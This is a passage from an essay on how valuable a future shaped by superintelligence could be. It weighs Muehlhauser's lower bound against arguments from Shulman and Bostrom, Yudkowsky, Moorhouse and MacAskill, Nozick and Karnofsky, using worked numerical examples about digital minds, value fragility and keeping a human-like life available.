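The gains in the table can't all be multiplied together, though. Running a mind a thousand times faster takes roughly a thousand times as much hardware, so the same computers provide about the same total years of experience whether they run one fast mind or a thousand slower ones. Speed matters because it gives the extra years to somebody who already exists, which should appeal to people who see no value in creating new people.

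Copying has the opposite effect. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom define "super-beneficiaries" as individuals who are unusually good at turning resources into their own well-being, but a large population of copies could consist of ordinary individuals. The difference doesn't affect total well-being, but it matters a great deal to someone who cares only about making existing people happy.

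Shulman and Bostrom argue from evolution that pleasure could be more intense. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future chances to reproduce, whereas no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure, and a designer could correct the imbalance. This argument is plausible but speculative, since nobody knows what limits the intensity of an experience.

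Their argument about size is simpler. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs as minds get bigger, the best use of resources is a huge number of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster, a few giant minds are best. Minds of about our size would be best only by coincidence, unless well-being is somehow tied to human nature.

They think having so many ways makes it more likely that at least one will work. But nearly all of them depend on the assumption that digital minds can have welfare, just as the five bridge designs all relied on one assumption. Wants that are easy to satisfy may not require consciousness, but it is hard to believe that a universe full of minds satisfied because fourteen stars exist would be wonderful.

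A bound based on biological people doesn't change if digital minds feel nothing. But if they feel as much as we do, the best outcome could easily be hundreds of times better than that bound.

### Better and more frightening

A future could also be good in a way we would not recognise. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky expects he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. He thinks the improvements in a successful future would disturb us in the same way, even if that future had no hidden flaw.

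Yudkowsky tried to invent such a world by adding every idea that offended him but that somebody could reasonably defend. For example, people in this world never discuss science in public, for the same reason we avoid giving away the end of a film. He had always thought of science as public knowledge, but he eventually began to wonder whether textbooks do take the fun out of it. His doubt is weak evidence that the idea is good, since people often grow fond of things they have made.

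He also warns that most shocking changes are not improvements. Suppose only one radical change in 1,000 would make the world better, and that all of the good changes and 90% of the rest would shock us. Learning that a change is shocking then raises the probability that it is good from 0.1% to about 0.11%, so our discomfort is almost no evidence either way.

In *Value is Fragile*, published later the same month, Yudkowsky sets a limit on how strange a good future can be. He claims that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals shaping it inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise those morals. One of his examples is a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time.

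The two essays are compatible. Yudkowsky would be happy with a civilisation of bizarre creatures pursuing things he couldn't understand, provided their values had grown out of ours. His claim therefore supports the conditional claim's premise of shared values.

But if small errors in values are so destructive, differences between people could be too. Two thoughtful people might reflect for a century and still disagree about how much variety a good life needs, and each might see the other's ideal future as nearly worthless. Fragility also depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that fills the universe with its favourite experience leaves no room for anyone else's values. It would do far less damage if it controlled a single galaxy and respected its neighbours.

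### One pair of futures and two standards

A made-up example shows what happens to the bound when standards change. Suppose people could bring about a human-like future or a strange one. Extinction is worth zero by either standard, and the two futures are worth:

| Future | By present values | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 100 | 10 |
| Strange | 40 | 1,000 |

The best-case claim holds by either standard, though the number differs. By present values, the best achievable future is worth at least 100 because the human-like future is achievable. After reflection, the same reasoning shows only that the best is worth at least 10. The true maximum by that second standard is 1,000, but someone who can describe only the human-like future can't show this. If they don't know which standard is right, they can safely claim only 10 as the minimum.

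Whether the conditional claim holds depends on which standard the agent uses. If it uses our reflective values, it will choose the strange future. That future meets the bound set by our reflective values, since 1,000 is more than 10, but falls below the bound set by our present values, since 40 is less than 100. If the agent uses our present values, it will choose the human-like future, which meets both bounds.

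By the reflective standard, the human-like future wastes 99% of what was available, which weighs against favouring present values. But choosing the strange future gives up 60% of what we could have had by the values we hold today, and we may experience that as a loss if we never come to share the reflective values.

Someone who is unsure which standard is right might choose the future with the higher expected value. Let p be the probability that the reflective standard is right. Taking the numbers at face value, the strange future is better when

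40(1 − p) + 1,000p > 100(1 − p) + 10p

This is true when p is above about 6%. But the two columns may not use the same unit. If we rescale each column so that its best future is worth 1, the strange future is better only when p is above about 38%. The example gives no basis for choosing between these scales.

The reflective score deserves weight only if people would approve, judging by what they value now, of how they came to give it. One person might come to love jazz by listening to a lot of it, and another because somebody tampered with their brain. They could give the same score to a world full of jazz, but only the first seems to have learned anything. A very persuasive AI could likewise change people's values without improving them.

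### How much a pleasant world could miss

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a future could be very pleasant and still lose most of its possible value. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy and free, on Earth or elsewhere. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. This utopia is at least as attractive as the world Muehlhauser describes.

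They compare this with a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half that value. They measure value through gambles. If a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, then the common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future.

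Few people would take that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. They start from history. Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other terrible wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. A future society could make similar mistakes while giving its citizens nearly everything they want:

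- It might treat digital beings as property, so that trillions of them have much worse lives than they could have had.
- It might fill the world with blissful machines when well-being really requires friendship and knowledge, or the reverse.
- It might stay in one solar system when a larger population would have been far better.
- It might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural.

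The model treats the value of the future as a product of several factors, each chosen at random between 0 and 1. The reported figures fit five factors. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and even one at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. A mostly great future has to be worth at least half as much as one at the 99.99th percentile, which is worth about 0.64. That sets the threshold at 0.32, which only about 0.6% of futures reach.

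This result depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If value were their average instead, about 62% of futures would be mostly great. The result also depends on large errors being common. If no factor ever fell below 0.9, the product would never fall below 0.59, and every future would be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill's historical examples are evidence that large errors are common, but they don't show that one large error removes most of the value even when everything else goes well.

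Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument compares views about how value grows with resources. On some views, value grows in proportion to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within our influence, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect a few uses of matter and energy to be much better than all others, so on these views even filling all the galaxies wouldn't be enough to achieve that future. They cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

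Other views put a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows almost in proportion. A ceiling on what humanity itself contributes is more promising for the common-sense utopia, which might get halfway there. To see what happens next, suppose good things are worth

1 − 2^(−x)

where x is the number of common-sense utopias' worth of good. A civilisation that spans all the galaxies scores almost exactly 1. But if we measure bad things on the same curve and subtract them, one solar system's worth of misery anywhere in those galaxies costs 0.5. On this view, a mostly great future has to be almost completely free of suffering.

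We could avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, which makes a mostly great future much easier to reach. But suppose a universe has a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad, so it is worth nothing overall. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would then make it mostly great, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find implausible. They conclude that most reasonable views are "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best.

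A sceptic could reverse the argument and keep the ceiling, on the grounds that its odd consequences are easier to believe than the claim that a happy planet is almost worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider only views that can rank every pair of gambles, so the argument doesn't cover someone who thinks that some futures can't be compared.

Uncertainty about ethics can make Muehlhauser's bound look fairly tight or extremely loose, depending on how much we think is at stake on each ethical view. In one of their examples, three views are equally likely, and the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future on one of them and 0.8 on the other two. The average is about 0.53. But if we decide that a thousand times as much is at stake on the first view as on each of the others, the weighted average falls to about 0.002.

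One commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, pointed out that people don't agree on what "best" means, and the person who replied conceded that the work is exploratory. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, similarly notes that one person's utopia may be far from utopian for someone else. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his wider project is that nobody knows how easily people could make good futures better.

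None of this contradicts Muehlhauser, because Moorhouse and MacAskill explicitly assume that nobody is making a more serious effort than today to find and promote the best outcomes, but a superintelligence with our reflective values would make that effort. Their argument is also mostly about how far a pleasant world falls short of the best one.

### Whether the model is good at all

A lower bound can be loose and still be valid, but not if it overstates the value of the human-like future. If life in that future would be worse than it sounds, its value by present standards could be well below 100.

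The philosopher Robert Nozick raised one such worry in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked while you floated in a tank. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of doing so.

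Muehlhauser's simulated worlds are uncomfortably similar. He notes that some people left *Avatar* depressed because they couldn't live on Pandora. But people who moved into his simulated version would presumably know it was a simulation, and if they went in together, their friendships would be real. A cautious estimate could count those friendships and give little credit for defeating imaginary enemies.

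People may also resist Nozick's machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their life outside, roughly half said they would stay.

Yudkowsky's Fun Theory, a series of essays that includes *Eutopia is Scary*, addresses the broader worry that people would run out of worthwhile things to do. He argues that a good life needs new and increasingly difficult challenges, and that people need to make decisions that affect their own future. He therefore dislikes how, in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vastly more intelligent machines handle everything important while humans live in great comfort. A superintelligence that solved all our problems could leave us in the same position.

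Bostrom takes this further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He argues that machines could remove the point of much of what we do in our free time, as well as take our jobs. There would be no practical reason to exercise if a pill made you just as fit, or to study if you could download the knowledge. A machine might even be better than parents at looking after their children.

He thinks a good deal would remain. People could still enjoy themselves, and many activities are worth doing for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole without carrying it. Other people can also give us purposes that a machine can't fulfil for us, such as when your grandmother wants a cake that you baked yourself.

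Chess offers some evidence that he is right. Computers have been better than the world champion for decades, and the game is more popular than ever. The example is less reassuring for a doctor whose satisfaction comes from saving people who would otherwise die. To set a careful value bound, we should assume that this satisfaction will disappear and check that the people who are no longer ill gain more than the doctor loses.

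### What people think of described utopias

Yudkowsky complains, in an essay for the same series quoted in *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story*, that every utopia ever constructed has been "a place where you wouldn't actually want to live". Karnofsky, who proposed the digital people described earlier, tried to test something like this, as reported in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*. He collected utopias from existing writing, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people, recruited through the survey service Positly, to rate them on a five-point scale.

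No utopia averaged as high as 4. The best-scoring one let people do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else, and made everyone rich enough to afford it. In its description, everyone also felt happy and fulfilled, which may have made it easier to like. A utopia centred on government scored very badly, although most of the respondents were on the political left.

Single features scored much higher. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all scored at least 4.5. He thinks complete utopias score worse because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. A world without conflict seems to have no stories, and any description of daily life will put off people who want to live differently.

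These were reactions to short descriptions, so they are poor evidence about how people would feel after living in such places. Karnofsky suspects that a description of today's world would have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents gave a utopia 5 and the other half gave it 2, its average would be 3.5, even though it was ideal for half of them.

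For Muehlhauser's purposes, the high scores are more useful than the low ones. His examples without pain, death and poverty mostly remove something bad from a familiar world, which respondents tended to like. Karnofsky's most cautious utopia is today's world without cancer. It is a safer example to include than a lifetime on Pandora because hardly anyone would object to it. It isn't very inspiring, but that matters less for a lower bound.

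### Keeping a human-like life available

One way to deal with this disagreement is to let people choose. If the future always included a good human-like life for anyone who wanted it, perhaps nobody would have to accept a worse life than the one in Muehlhauser's model, however strange everything else became.

Nozick proposed a framework of this kind, in which people form their own communities and are free to leave them. Karnofsky's version is a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without its worst features, another to constant pleasure, and the other two to worlds in between. People also choose how they can change their minds later. They might keep a passcode that lets them leave at any moment, or forget the waiting room and find themselves back in it after ten years. Anyone can design a new world and add a door to it.

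Keeping the option of a human-like future could take only a very small share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of all resources to digital super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it might also be more than 90% as good for ordinary humans as having everything themselves, because the total would be so large. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is around two billion times the energy people use today.

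In the earlier example with two standards, an agent could make 99.99% of the future strange and keep the rest human-like. By the reflective standard, the result is worth about 999.9. By present values, it might be worth 90 or more if we mainly want existing people and their descendants to live well. If we care equally about every part of the universe, it is worth only 40.006, because nearly all of it is still strange. The compromise works only if a small share of the future can mostly satisfy at least one of the standards.

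The arrangement also has to last. Digital minds could soon vastly outnumber humans, and if each had a vote, they could vote to take back the human share. An equal basic income would become a problem even sooner, because copies could multiply until each payment was too small to keep a human alive. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. They compare this with protecting other expensive minorities, such as white rhinos and the British royal family, but they worry about the ethics of designing minds to consent.

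A guarantee strong enough to protect the human-like life forever could also make a terrible mistake permanent. In the interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, MacAskill explains that an advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because people could copy its goals exactly and correct any drift. For example, the humans in the reserve might rely on digital servants. MacAskill points out that this vision stops being attractive if the servants have moral status, and a permanent guarantee might make it impossible to free them.

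The value of living a human life also depends on who else chooses it, so the option can lose most of its value even if it remains legal. If 99% of today's population chose something else, about 80 million people would remain, which is roughly the population of Germany and enough for a varied society. If only a hundred remained, they would have food and medicine but probably no orchestra and few people to marry.

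Children raise a harder problem. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have kept an older way of life inside a modern country, and their population is growing quickly. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. The decision helped preserve the community, but it left some children less prepared to leave it. Parents behind the human-like door would face the same conflict with much more at stake, because their children might give up thousands of years of life.

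The reply therefore supports a weaker claim than Muehlhauser's bound. If the guarantee holds and enough people stay, those who want a human-like life can have one. The world as a whole could still be worth less than 100, because the rest of it could be full of misery.

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* argues more generally for keeping options open. Past generations were confident about their ideal societies, many of which look dystopian to us. The essay therefore recommends "viatopia", a society that can find its own way to a very good future without settling the details in advance. On this view, the human-like option is useful mainly because it lets people change their minds, which they can only do if the other options stay open too.

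### Decisions a loose bound can settle

The future in Muehlhauser's model could still be worth having even if the best feasible future is a billion times better. The gain over today's world would be just as large. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the people behind the series argues that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow, and that today's world might score no higher even without its harm and pain.

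Whether a loose bound matters depends on the decision. Suppose a project sacrifices 5 units of value to raise the chance of a good future instead of extinction by ten percentage points. The project is worth doing if a good future is worth more than 50 units. A lower bound of 100 settles this, even if the true value is a million.

Suppose people can choose between the human-like future, worth 100, for certain and a gamble that ends in either the best possible future or extinction. If the best future is worth 1,000, the gamble makes sense when its chance of success is above 10%. If the best future is worth a million, a chance above 0.01% is enough. Both values are consistent with the bound, which establishes only that the best future is worth at least 100.

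The first decision isn't completely safe either. If the human-like future might be worth only 10 after reflection, the bound no longer guarantees that the project is worth doing.
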